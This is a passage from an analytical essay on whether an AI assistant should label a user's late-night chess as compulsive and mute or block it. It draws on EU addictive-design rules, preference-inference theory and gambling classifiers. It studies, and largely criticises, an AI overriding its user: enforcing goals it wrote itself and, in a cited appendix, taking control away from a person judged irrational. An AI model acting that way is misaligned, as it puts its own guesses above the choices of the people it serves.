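All these replies assume that Dana set the goals herself, but the assistant wrote the last entry in her profile. It inferred that she wants to be asleep by midnight and showed her the entry at breakfast, and she tapped "accept" on her way to the kettle. If that entry had the same authority as the others, the assistant could overrule her at night by citing its own inference.

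Research prototypes already write such entries. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Behavior Latticing* that people often struggle to put their motives into words, so a system should infer them. Their system groups observations of what a person does on a computer and uses a language model to write "insights" about why. One example is that a woman called Amy prefers a particular writing program because it reinforces her identity as a serious academic. On a scale from −3 to 3, raters gave the insights 1.17 for depth and 1.30 for accuracy, compared with −0.37 and 1.72 for an existing method. In a trial with 12 people, an AI agent guided by the insights was better at addressing their underlying needs.

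Such insights could help Dana notice something true about herself, but they could also be flattering, plausible and wrong, and she might accept one because it sounds perceptive. The system at least links each insight to its evidence, much as Kay's toolkit did, so Dana could see that "wants to be asleep by midnight" is based on two alarms and a search for blackout curtains.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too stark but close to the truth, and adds that even Ulysses put wax in his rowers' ears. A company that drafts its users' goals and then enforces them is binding other people, even if it asks them to accept the goals first.

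For this reason, the assistant's entry in the table lasts only a month and can be loosened without delay. Dana can delete it at one in the morning, and the change takes effect immediately. It becomes a precommitment only if she rewrites it in her own words and confirms it on several days, and the assistant shouldn't treat silence as agreement. Many users will never do this, and some will never open the profile. They have made no earlier decision for the assistant to enforce, so it has only its own guess to go on.

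## The view that the product should change instead

Override, appeal and profile editing all require the user to do something, and users who never open their goal profile are unlikely to write an appeal either. Some critics therefore think the chess site should change first. If it stopped offering Dana a one-tap rematch at one in the morning, she might go to bed, and nobody would have to decide whether her playing was compulsive.

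### Who does the work and who is at fault

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, objects to laws that make people protect themselves against practices that companies design, test and profit from. She advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. She writes about off switches, but much of her argument also applies to appeals. Exhaustion, loneliness and money worries change how people respond to commercial pressure, and companies can detect such states and adapt to them. The product has therefore already worn down the person who has to find the setting or write the appeal. Dana, for example, would have to explain her evenings to a reviewer after three short nights.

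Few people use the controls they already have. EU law requires TikTok to offer a feed that isn't personalised, but only 0.2 per cent of users choose it, according to an unnamed official quoted in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). Many of the others no doubt prefer the personalised feed, so the figure doesn't measure how many people need help, but it suggests that an optional control will miss most of those who do.

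The label may also blame the user for an effect of the product's design. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, argue that addictive design follows predictably from business models that depend on engagement. Suppose the chess site tried five rematch buttons and kept the one that produced the most games. The button would then partly explain Dana's four late nights, but the assistant would record them as a fact about her. *Situating Vulnerability* draws on philosophers who similarly object that labels for vulnerable groups place the problem in the person instead of in the relations that expose them to harm. Even if Dana's appeal removed the label, the site would still have the same button.

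An American jury has already faulted the product. According to Dagens PS's *EU vill minska mobilberoendet*, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent by ten votes to two in March 2026 and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Both companies say they will appeal.

Finally, a successful appeal helps only the player who made it, unless the company also corrects its model. It does nothing for players who never noticed the muting or were too ashamed to complain, whereas changing the button would apply to every player on the same night.

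### What European regulators want changed

The European Commission has taken this approach under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes large platforms responsible for assessing and reducing the risks their services create. In February 2026 it issued preliminary findings against TikTok. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thought rewarding users with an endless supply of new videos could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account of its platform "categorically false". In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. It wants their owner, Meta, to disable autoplay and infinite scroll, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU*.

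The European Commission announced a third set of findings, which bears more directly on Dana's assistant, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* on 6 November. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness or body image. ČT24's *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK* reports the Commission's finding that pressing TikTok's "not interested" button may change little, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over the user's stated wish. According to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, the Commission wants TikTok to give explicit preferences more weight and stop relying on viewing time to choose videos, among other changes.

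That would discount time spent watching as evidence of what any user wants, so TikTok would not need to work out which of its users were compulsive.

All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can respond before the Commission decides. It can then fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. According to mitk.am, the Commission has now accused TikTok five times of breaking EU rules but has not yet fined it.

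The DSA covers only online intermediaries, such as social networks and marketplaces. On 11 November the Commission proposed a broader consumer protection law, the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a companion proposal on children, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply twelve months after entering into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

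Article 17 of the proposal applies to services whose design foreseeably encourages compulsive or excessive use. According to the National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, such a service would have to give its users an off switch for:

- autoplay, and feeds that never pause
- alerts that nothing the user did has prompted
- streaks and other prizes for coming back on schedule
- anything that imitates a friendship or romance

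Dana could therefore turn off a chess site's streaks, though it isn't clear that the list includes a one-tap rematch. The proposal doesn't define when use becomes compulsive, but the National Law Review expects companies' own data to settle many cases, since a company that refined a feature to increase time spent can hardly claim that it couldn't foresee the effect. This is much easier to establish than whether Dana endorses her games, which her reviewer must judge without any document that could show it, because test results and internal emails can reveal what a company expected a button to do.

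In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome two definitions in the draft. Under the first, continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, so the law can cover a free site where Dana never buys anything. Under the second, personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable, as can age or disability. However, the circumstance must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment, and an ordinary late night probably isn't.

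The off switch is a compromise that leaves users to turn the features off themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58 per cent wanted people to opt in. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Social Democrats in the European Parliament call for addictive features to stay off until the user explicitly agrees to them, and a Dutch Green member of the Parliament calls the Commission's choice a "historic mistake".

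### New York and California

American states have set stricter defaults, but only for children. New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act bars platforms from giving users under 18 a personalised feed, or notifying them about it at night, without a parent's consent. The final rules, which Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act* dates to 28 July 2026, cover platforms where such feeds take up at least 20 per cent of active users' time, with exemptions for smaller platforms. The law takes effect on 25 January 2027, but according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act*, the attorney general can sue violators only after 24 July.

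California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. A federal appeals court left most of it in place in September 2025. The law as passed requires platforms to start checking users' ages on 1 January 2027.

New York's quiet hours mute every child's notifications from midnight to six, almost exactly when Dana's assistant mutes her invitations. They apply whether or not a child has a problem, so no child has a finding of compulsion to dispute. A platform may still mistake an adult for a child, but the adult can prove her age. Dagens PS reports that Meta accepted a similar default in an August 2026 settlement with 29 states, under which teenagers on Facebook and Instagram start with a limit of two hours a day.

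### When companies withdraw the feature

China provides an example of what can go wrong. Its measures on companion chatbots forbid virtual partners only for minors. But around the time they took effect in July 2026, three of the country's main AI services, ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao, suspended the features that let users create characters and treat them as friends or lovers. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported the suspensions on the day the rules began. The services kept basic conversation, including emotional support, according to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

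The companies went further than the rules required. They may have found it cheaper to drop the feature than to check millions of people for signs of dependence and answer for every mistake.

Users described the change as a forced separation. Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper, relays social media posts that Bloomberg found. One person wrote that they had lost, overnight, a relationship built over years. Another wrote that they cried every day, and a third that they could not go on living. These users could complain to the company, but they couldn't appeal by showing that it had misjudged them, because it hadn't judged them individually. Under a classification system, a contented user could at least have argued that she was a false positive.

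It is hard to know how much weight to give the posts. People in distress are more likely to post than people who were not much bothered, and nobody has counted either group. Crying every day over a lost companion may also be either grief for something valuable or a sign of the dependence the rules were meant to prevent. The difficulty with Dana's objection therefore remains when a whole population objects.

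The Global Times asked some young users how they had adapted. A 16-year-old in Henan, who had turned to Doubao when he had nobody to talk to about his problems, stopped using it after the suspension. A younger student could still create characters elsewhere, and said she easily sent more than a thousand messages in one session in an app's adult mode. Lin Jing, a 20-year-old who talked to a companion almost every day, was content with a milder change. Her app now shows how long she has been chatting, which she said helps her keep track of time.

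*Situating Vulnerability*, which has an author who works for the Chinese technology company Ant Group, predicted both kinds of loss. It argues that uniform restriction takes support away from isolated people who were benefiting from it, and drives others to less supervised substitutes. Three interviews can't show how common either outcome is, but the boy in Henan and the girl in adult mode fit the prediction.

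### Contesting a rule that applies to everyone

Defenders of general rules can reply that people like Dana can contest them by answering a public consultation, writing to their representative or joining a campaign. The Digital Fairness Act went through such a consultation in 2025, and Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72 per cent of respondents wanted new binding rules. But people who answer consultations on addictive design are probably more worried about it than most, and the contented player who would lose her rematches may never hear of the consultation.

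Collective pressure can also change a system already in use. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 cases in which affected individuals, public interest groups, workers and sometimes regulators made explicit demands of those responsible for an AI system. British students, for example, forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that had graded their A-levels. Institutions often resisted by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, justifying the algorithm, avoiding scrutiny, restricting the challenge itself, or making a small concession to gain time. Success was often partial or reversible. The researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so failures that drew little attention are probably missing and the true success rate may be lower.

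Pi and colleagues also found that challenges depend on how tangible the harm is and whether people can attribute it to someone. The students had a grade on paper and an obvious opponent. The Chinese users had a clear loss, but their posts were mostly laments, and the study excluded general online discussion because it makes no demand of anyone in particular. Players who dislike a new pause between games would have a clear grievance and an obvious company to complain to. But a successful campaign would change the rule for every player, so Dana could not use it to get an exception on the grounds that her friend lives abroad.

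### The cost to people with no problem

A general rule also restricts people who don't need it. Let q be the share of users who are compulsive, b the benefit of the rule to each of them, and c its cost to each of the others. The rule does more good than harm when

qb > (1 − q)c.

Suppose 5 of every 100 late-night players are compulsive. If a ten-minute pause between games after midnight benefits each of those five by 2 units and harms each of the other 95 by 0.05, it does 10 units of good and 4.75 of harm. If closing the site at midnight benefits each compulsive player by 4 units but harms each of the others by 6, it does 20 units of good and 570 of harm. With these invented figures, the pause is justified and the closure clearly isn't, although both change the product without classifying anyone.

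A large loss to a few people may also not show up in the totals. Most users of Doubao may have lost only a minor amusement, while some lost the companion they spoke to every night. An off-by-default setting would be better for that minority than removal, because they could turn the feature back on. But an unwilling Dana could also turn it on at 12:40 a.m., so the setting might need a cooling-off period, and the user would again have to manage her own protection.

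### What Dana's assistant would still have to decide

The maker of Dana's assistant can't redesign the chess site. The assistant controls only her notifications, her schedule and its own suggestions, but its maker could set general rules for those. For example, it might hold back non-urgent notifications from every app after eleven, for all users, until they asked for something else. Dana's invitations would then be held back for the same reason as everyone else's, and she would know why.

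But suppose Dana has a free Saturday afternoon and asks the assistant for ideas. If it ranks activities by the hours she has spent on them, chess comes first, largely because of the late sessions. If it follows the Commission's advice to TikTok and ignores time spent, it also loses its evidence that she likes running and podcasts, and has to rely on what she has told it, which may be very little. Any compromise counts some of her hours less than others, and the assistant needs a reason for the difference. If the reason is that the late games look compulsive, Dana again has a classification to dispute.

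A better product would at least make Dana's choices easier to interpret. If the site dropped the one-tap rematch and the late invitations, and she still played past midnight four nights a week, the assistant could no longer attribute much of her playing to those features. It would still have to work out whether she was playing because she craved it or because she enjoyed it.

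## Whether behaviour can show that a choice is compulsive

If Dana's logs could show whether she craves her late games or enjoys them, a reviewer could settle most disputes over the label by checking the records. People who think behaviour can show this therefore have good reason to favour an appeal, while those who doubt it have more reason to rely on Dana's word, on goals she set earlier, or on a product that needs no classification.

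### One set of choices, many sets of goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle it. They describe a person by two things. A reward function, R, gives a value to each action in each situation and so represents what the person wants. A planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and weaknesses. Together they produce the person's policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation:

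p(R) = π.

An observer sees only a person's behaviour and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows the person's policy π completely, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, the person's behaviour is compatible with any reward function, and so with any set of goals, because each reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and always produces π.

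That planner is absurd, but more plausible ones cause the same trouble. Suppose that Dana plays at midnight whenever somebody has invited her and goes to bed whenever nobody has. Here are two readings, with invented values:

- **Hobby.** A game with someone who has invited her is worth 5 to Dana, a game with a stranger is worth 2, and sleep is worth 3. She does whatever is worth most.
- **Compulsion.** Any game is worth 2 and sleep is worth 3. But an invitation on the screen exerts a pull of 3, which affects what she does without making the game any better. An invited game gets 2 + 3 = 5 against 3 for sleep, so she plays.

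The hobby reading and the compulsion reading both predict what she does every night. Muting the invitations would not show which is right, because she would go to bed either way. But muting would leave her 2 units a night worse off if the hobby reading is right, and 1 unit better off if the compulsion reading is right.

The assistant cannot avoid the problem by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss it could cause.

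### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that reproduces Dana's behaviour must contain roughly as much information as the behaviour itself, so it can't be much simpler. Some implausible pairs come close to that minimum. In one, Dana wants nothing and just behaves as she does. In another, she is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does at each moment. In a third, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option.

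A realistic account is longer because it has to specify how strong each weakness is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. For Dana, it would have to state how strongly an invitation tempts her at midnight compared with ten o'clock. This part of the argument is informal, and they present it as a conjecture. The proof about the silly pairs also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which a favoured answer is the shortest.

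Choosing the simplest explanation cannot even distinguish a set of goals from its opposite. If every value in the hobby reading is reversed, an invited game is worth −5, a game with a stranger −2 and sleep −3. If Dana then always chooses the lowest number, she still plays when invited and sleeps otherwise, and the program is hardly any longer. Nobody would believe that Dana hates chess and consistently acts against her own interests, but nothing in the log rules it out. The hobby and compulsion readings are also about equally simple, since each needs three numbers and a short rule.

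### The assumption Dana can dispute

People regularly judge each other's weaknesses and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions are not learned from observation. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few would let a machine infer the rest from data. So the theorem does not mean that every interpretation of Dana's behaviour is equally good.

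Classifying Dana's behaviour as compulsive requires a premise as well as a log, such as "an invitation after midnight distorts her choice rather than offering her something she values." Dana can accept every entry in the log and still dispute that premise, so the notice the company sends her should state it too.

Interpreting evidence about a person's thinking, and not just their behaviour, would also require assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice matching Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who could see her reasoning could tell which, but only if they already knew what each step meant. Asking her would help, though people's accounts of their own values can change with details as trivial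 as the order of the questions.

Armstrong and Mindermann's appendix also shows how far a system might go once it had accepted that a person was irrational. Milli and colleagues had argued that a robot should sometimes disobey a person who makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann add that the robot that best served such a person's preferences would take control away from that person. Under their definition, even failing to make Dana perfectly rational counts as overriding her preferences. They acknowledge that the mathematics does not yet capture self-determination, so it cannot represent Dana's objection that her evenings are none of the assistant's business.

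### Building temptation into the model

Designers get around the theorem by choosing assumptions. The diner model that Evans and colleagues built uses the curve in Elster's example but divides by 1 + kd, where d is the number of steps away and a larger k means more impatience. It also assumes that a person prone to temptation is either naive, expecting to stick to the plan but failing to, or sophisticated, foreseeing the temptation and avoiding it. In the simulated town, the naive diner sets out on the shortest route to the vegetarian café but goes into a donut shop on the way, while the sophisticated diner takes a longer route to avoid it.

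The model starts by treating all values of the diner's tastes, impatience and randomness as equally likely within set limits, then gives more weight to the combinations that best predict the observed route. A detour is useful evidence because it takes extra effort. If Dana leaves her laptop downstairs every night, she may be sophisticated, meaning that she expects to be tempted.

She may also keep her charger there. When Evans and colleagues gave the model no record of the diner's tastes and allowed for the diner being wrong about which places were open, mistaken beliefs and ordinary preferences explained the route better than temptation did. Temptation could explain the naive diner's route only if the café was a little better than the donuts. The model also needs a value for k, the discount rate. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 paper on systems that must act in a person's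 interests, points out that designers have to assume this rate or fit it to the behaviour they are trying to explain.

Evans and colleagues tested the model against human judgement. Of 50 people who saw the diner choose donuts twice and the café once, 54 per cent thought the diner preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. The margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. Because the diner was fictional, agreement shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. The researchers want a better standard than human guesses.

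### Long sessions with little benefit

The model that Kleinberg and colleagues built divides the user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. Applied to chess, it works as follows. After each game, the reflective side wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, the impulsive side starts another game anyway with probability p, which the paper calls "moreishness". A game the reflective side wants is worth v on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. The expected number of games in a session is

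1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected net benefit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first part of each formula covers the games Dana wanted. The second covers the extra games, which give her no benefit and cost her W each.

Let v be 3 and W be 1. If q is 0.8 and p is 0, Dana wants five games, plays five and gains 10. If q is 0.5 and p is 0.75, she wants two games but still plays five, and gains 4 − 3 = 1. Her average session length is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which one describes her.

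The model assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. Sugden would reject that, because he regards both moods as equally Dana's. The model also assumes that the reflective side decides whether to start a session, and starts one only if it expects to gain overall. Dana's return four nights a week would then mean that her evenings are worth having and only the last few games are a mistake. That supports a limit of two games rather than a block. But Kleinberg and colleagues make an exception for content that reaches people without their deciding to visit, such as videos shared through another app. An invitation to play might work the same way, which would give the assistant some reason to mute it.

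The paper suggests estimating moreishness by asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing that with the time they do spend. The platform could also add breaks, which give users who are merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who still want more will carry on. The assistant could suggest a short pause after each game and see how often Dana goes to bed. But she might leave because the pause is tedious, and Kleinberg and colleagues accept that such conclusions depend on the designer's intuition about what a feature does.

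### Inferring motives from logs and explanations

Newer systems infer motives from a wider range of evidence. The software that Zhao and colleagues built can use chat histories or screenshots, and the motive it infers can depend on which observations it groups together. A user who juggles administrative tasks seems prone to overcommitment if the system also considers her volunteering for extra work, but seems to be procrastinating if it considers her unfinished priorities instead. Dana's late games could likewise suggest friendship when grouped with her messages to an opponent abroad, or avoidance when grouped with an overdue tax return, and both inferences would be based on real evidence.

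Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) used a Dutch survey in which 1,376 people divided points among energy policies and 876 of them explained at least one choice. Someone might support a policy that the researchers associate with sustainability but mention only saving money. In such conflicts, three of the methods gave priority to the stated reason, and taking account of the conflicts brought the estimates of people's values closer to those of human evaluators. The researchers cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result and add their own assumption that people who deliberate about a choice reveal what they value in the reasons they give. That assumption is sensible for choices about solar panels, but Dana's dispute is about whether her reasons guide her choices.

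### How accurate gambling classifiers are

Gambling research offers a more direct test because it can compare a classifier's output with what players report about themselves. Most of the studies below use the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-item questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, where a score of 8 or more indicates high risk.

Heirene and colleagues (2026) matched the answers of 1,470 customers of two Australian betting sites with their account records. Models that used only behaviour had an area under the curve of 0.74 to 0.75. This means that, given one high-risk customer and one other customer chosen at random, a model would rank the high-risk customer higher about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing. Six months of records worked about as well as 30 days.

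Gamblers seem willing to accept a fair number of errors. In *Online Gamblers' Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Murch, French and Kairouz (2025) asked Canadian online gamblers how good a system should be before anyone uses it. The gamblers' answers implied that it should catch a minimum of about 74 per cent of real cases (sensitivity) and correctly leave alone a minimum of about 69 per cent of other people (specificity). The researchers concluded that many existing systems still need improvement.

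In *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models*, Murch, Kairouz and French (2023) tested whether models from 2019 still worked in 2022. In a conference summary of research on a Quebec gambling site, Murch reports a sensitivity of about 82 per cent in both years and a specificity of 72 per cent in 2019 and 74 per cent in 2022. The models therefore wrongly flagged more than a quarter of lower-risk players.

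An older study had similar limits. In *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) analysed 1,287 online casino players and described the accuracy as high. *Use of artificial intelligence within the gambling field*, a plan for a review of such research, reports areas under the curve of 0.73 and 0.67 for the two algorithms, which are better than chance but not high.

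These figures can be compared only roughly. *Online Gambling Detection Systems* (Ajhari, Aji and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies, nine of them on detecting harm, and found that their data and methods differed too much for direct comparison. It also warns that models lose accuracy as betting habits change.

Dana's assistant would probably do worse, because many of the strongest signs of harmful gambling involve money, and free online chess doesn't. Auer and Griffiths found that problem gamblers lost more per session, deposited more often within a session and emptied their accounts more often. They also describe a scheme, developed with five large British gambling companies, that scores each of nine signs of harm from 0 to 3. Late-night play is one of the nine. If Dana got the maximum for that and nothing for the rest, her total would be 3, and any total up to 7 counts as no risk.

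### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a much better classifier would wrongly flag many people if few users were compulsive. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users, of whom 2 per cent are compulsive, and its classifier has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. The classifier would correctly flag 1,600 of the 2,000 compulsive users, but it would also flag 5 per cent of the other 98,000, which is 4,900 people. Only about one in four of the 6,500 flags would be correct.

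The table compares this with Murch's 2022 rates, first for the same 2 per cent and then for 18 per cent. Auer and Griffiths cite a survey of online poker players in which 18 per cent counted as problem gamblers.

| Classifier | Compulsive users | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| Murch's 2022 rates | 2% | 1,638 | 25,539 | 6% |
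| Murch's 2022 rates | 18% | 14,738 | 21,369 | 41% |

The last two rows use the rates found in Quebec, which may not hold elsewhere. They still show how much the chance that a flag is right depends on the share of users who are compulsive, and nobody knows that share among people who play chess after midnight. A company that advertised "80 per cent sensitivity" would have told Dana almost nothing about whether its flag on her was right.

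By the thresholds worked out earlier, a flag that is right a quarter of the time could justify a reminder (0.2) but not a block (0.6). Other evidence about Dana could raise or lower that one-in-four estimate.

### Where the labels come from

Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also applies to a classifier that learns from labelled examples instead of inferring people's goals. Whoever chooses the labels has to make the disputed assumption about which behaviour is compulsive.

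Self-exclusion, in which gamblers ask a company to bar them, is a common label for gambling harm. In GREO's *Trial for a Repository for Industry Approaches to Customer Interaction* (2020), a report for Britain's Gambling Commission, 26 gambling companies described how they identify customers at risk. Their algorithms typically included behaviour seen in people who later excluded themselves, though some companies doubted how reliable those signs were. *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators*, a review of academic work, found that several studies had inferred harm from self-exclusions and closed accounts, while only a few had checked their high-risk groups against the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI).

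Self-exclusion is a poor substitute for a finding of compulsion. Auer and Griffiths note that many problem gamblers never exclude themselves, and that many people who exclude themselves have no gambling problem. In one study they cite, just over half of the players who closed their accounts for six months did so within a week of joining, and a fifth did so within a day. A model trained to predict self-exclusion may also pick out people who look after themselves. *Predicting self-exclusion among online gamblers*, which used data from several companies and countries, found that frequent use of tools such as spending limits was associated with later self-exclusion. Such a model could therefore count the limits in Dana's goal profile against her, as the British indicators could.

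Questionnaires are more direct, but their results depend on who answers. In Auer and Griffiths' 2022 study, players had to find the PGSI in the casino site's responsible gambling section without being prompted, so those who did were probably more worried about their gambling than most. Researchers also have to choose a cut-off score, which can change whether a player counts as a case. Heirene and colleagues tried 5 and 8, and *Development and validation of a prediction model for online gambling problems*, a French study, tried 1, 5 and 8.

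The questionnaire also measures something other than compulsion as defined here. Four of its items concern gambling behaviour and five concern bad consequences. A player who has lost a great deal could score highly even if her gambling doesn't conflict with what she wants on reflection.

The most serious difficulty is that some people deny having a problem. Suppose a compulsive gambler answers "never" to every question. The researchers record her as low-risk, and if the model flags her, they count it as a false positive. They do the same with a contented player who bets just as heavily. Some of the flags counted as false positives may therefore be correct, and the researchers cannot tell which. The study's sensitivity figure covers only people who admitted to a problem, so it doesn't measure how well the model detects compulsion in people who deny it.

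Those are the people most likely to contest a classification. If an assistant learned from questionnaires like these, it would judge Dana by how closely she resembled people whose own answers the researchers had accepted. If Dana had been in the study and said that her playing caused no problems, the researchers would have accepted her answer too, and trained the model not to flag players like her.

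## Whether an objection is evidence or a symptom

If Dana says she is fine after the assistant has flagged her behaviour as compulsive, it has to decide how much weight to give her denial. Accepting every denial would let compulsive play continue unchallenged, but contented players could not clear themselves if the assistant treated every denial as a symptom.

Both policies set the weight of an objection before anyone has made one. That weight can be worked out using probability, which also shows that treating every denial as a symptom is inconsistent.

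### What an objection does to the odds

Let p be the probability that a flagged user is compulsive before she responds. Let a be the share of compulsive users who object, and b the share of other flagged users who object. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a user who objects is compulsive is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The figures in this paragraph are illustrative. In the earlier example, one flag in four was right, so of 100 flagged users, 25 are compulsive and 75 are not. If 60 per cent of each group object, the objectors are 15 compulsive users and 45 others, and the chance that any one of them is compulsive is still one in four. An objection is evidence of whether a user is compulsive only if the two groups object at different rates, and those rates could well depend on when the assistant asks.

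| When the assistant asks | Compulsive users who object | Other users who object | Chance of compulsion after an objection | Chance after no objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a moment that affects both groups alike | 60% | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| During a game | 90% | 60% | 33% | 8% |
| The next morning | 40% | 80% | 14% | 50% |
| At night, counting only objections the user repeats after a day's delay | 20% | 70% | 9% | 47% |

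A denial counts as a symptom only in the second row, because during a game nearly every compulsive player wants the restriction lifted, while many contented players don't bother to argue. Objecting raises the probability of compulsion from 25 to 33 per cent, so not objecting must lower it, here to 8 per cent. The two results average to 25 per cent across all flagged users, so one answer can be a sign of compulsion only if another is a sign of its absence. An assistant that treats both "I'm fine" and "you're right" as signs of compulsion has decided before asking. A designer who wants denial to count against Dana therefore has to let acceptance count in her favour.

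The same words can also have opposite effects, depending on how the assistant collects the objection. Suppose other evidence had already put the probability that Dana's behaviour was compulsive at 70 per cent, above the 60 per cent needed for a block in the earlier figures. An objection during a game would raise it to 78 per cent, and the block would stand. An objection that she repeated after a day would lower it to 40 per cent, which would end the block and leave only a reminder.

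However, waiting a day also loses objections from contented users who forget or give up. The morning question draws objections from 60 of the 75 contented users and 10 of the 25 compulsive ones. With the day's delay, the figures are about 53 and 5. The delay halves the number of compulsive users who might wrongly clear themselves, but seven or eight contented users lose their chance to object.

The last column assumes that everyone saw the notice, so an assistant should not count silence from a user who may never have opened it. If Dana objects four times in one night, the assistant should not apply the formula four times, because the objections probably have the same cause.

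### What studies of denial have measured

Filling in such a table with real figures would require knowing how often people deny that their behaviour is compulsive, both when it is and when it is not. Research on addiction has concentrated on the first case.

In *The Neurocircuitry of Impaired Insight in Drug Addiction* (2009), Rita Goldstein and colleagues note that more than 80 per cent of addicted people don't seek treatment. They suggest that what looks like intentional deception might instead reflect dysfunction in the brain networks that support self-awareness, though they call the literature on insight in addiction scant. The 80 per cent figure is a poor measure of denial, since people also avoid treatment because of cost or shame, and a willing addict avoids it because he doesn't want to stop.

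Pickard (2016), in *Denial in Addiction*, describes denial as failing to believe something because believing it would cause psychological pain, despite evidence that would ordinarily be enough. A person in denial may demand more proof of unwelcome claims than of welcome ones, or may deceive himself while knowing better at some level. One drinker, a few weeks after a haemorrhage in his oesophagus, had convinced himself that scar tissue is stronger than normal tissue, and had taken home photographs of the repair as a reminder. Pickard distinguishes both from a general difficulty in registering one's own errors and losses, where the person isn't hiding anything from himself. She leaves open how far any of this applies to behavioural addictions, so it may not apply to chess.

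To tell denial from honest disagreement, Pickard adapts a test from the philosopher Al Mele. The test is whether most impartial people who reason about as well as the person does would accept the claim if they had the same evidence. A reviewer could try this with Dana's logs and a panel of chess players. It would work if she insisted that she rarely plays past one. It would work less well for the claim that her games conflict with what she wants on reflection, because the panel would have only the logs.

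Some researchers have tried to measure awareness without taking the person's word for it. Moeller, Konova and colleagues (2014), in *Functional, Structural, and Emotional Correlates of Impaired Insight in Cocaine Addiction*, had people choose repeatedly between kinds of picture, some showing cocaine, and then asked which kind they had chosen most. Of the 33 people with a cocaine use disorder, 15 answered incorrectly. When those 15 made mistakes in a separate test, they showed less activity in a brain region that helps people register why an error matters. Moeller and colleagues conclude that poor insight isn't simply minimisation and denial.

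The 20 healthy people in the comparison group all gave answers that matched their choices, because the researchers left out seven others whose answers did not. If those seven are counted, about 26 per cent of the healthy people were unaware of their own pattern, compared with 45 per cent of the cocaine users. With these rates, the formula would raise the probability of addiction from 25 per cent to only about 37 per cent for someone who was unaware. The difference between the two rates could also be due to chance, because the groups were so small.

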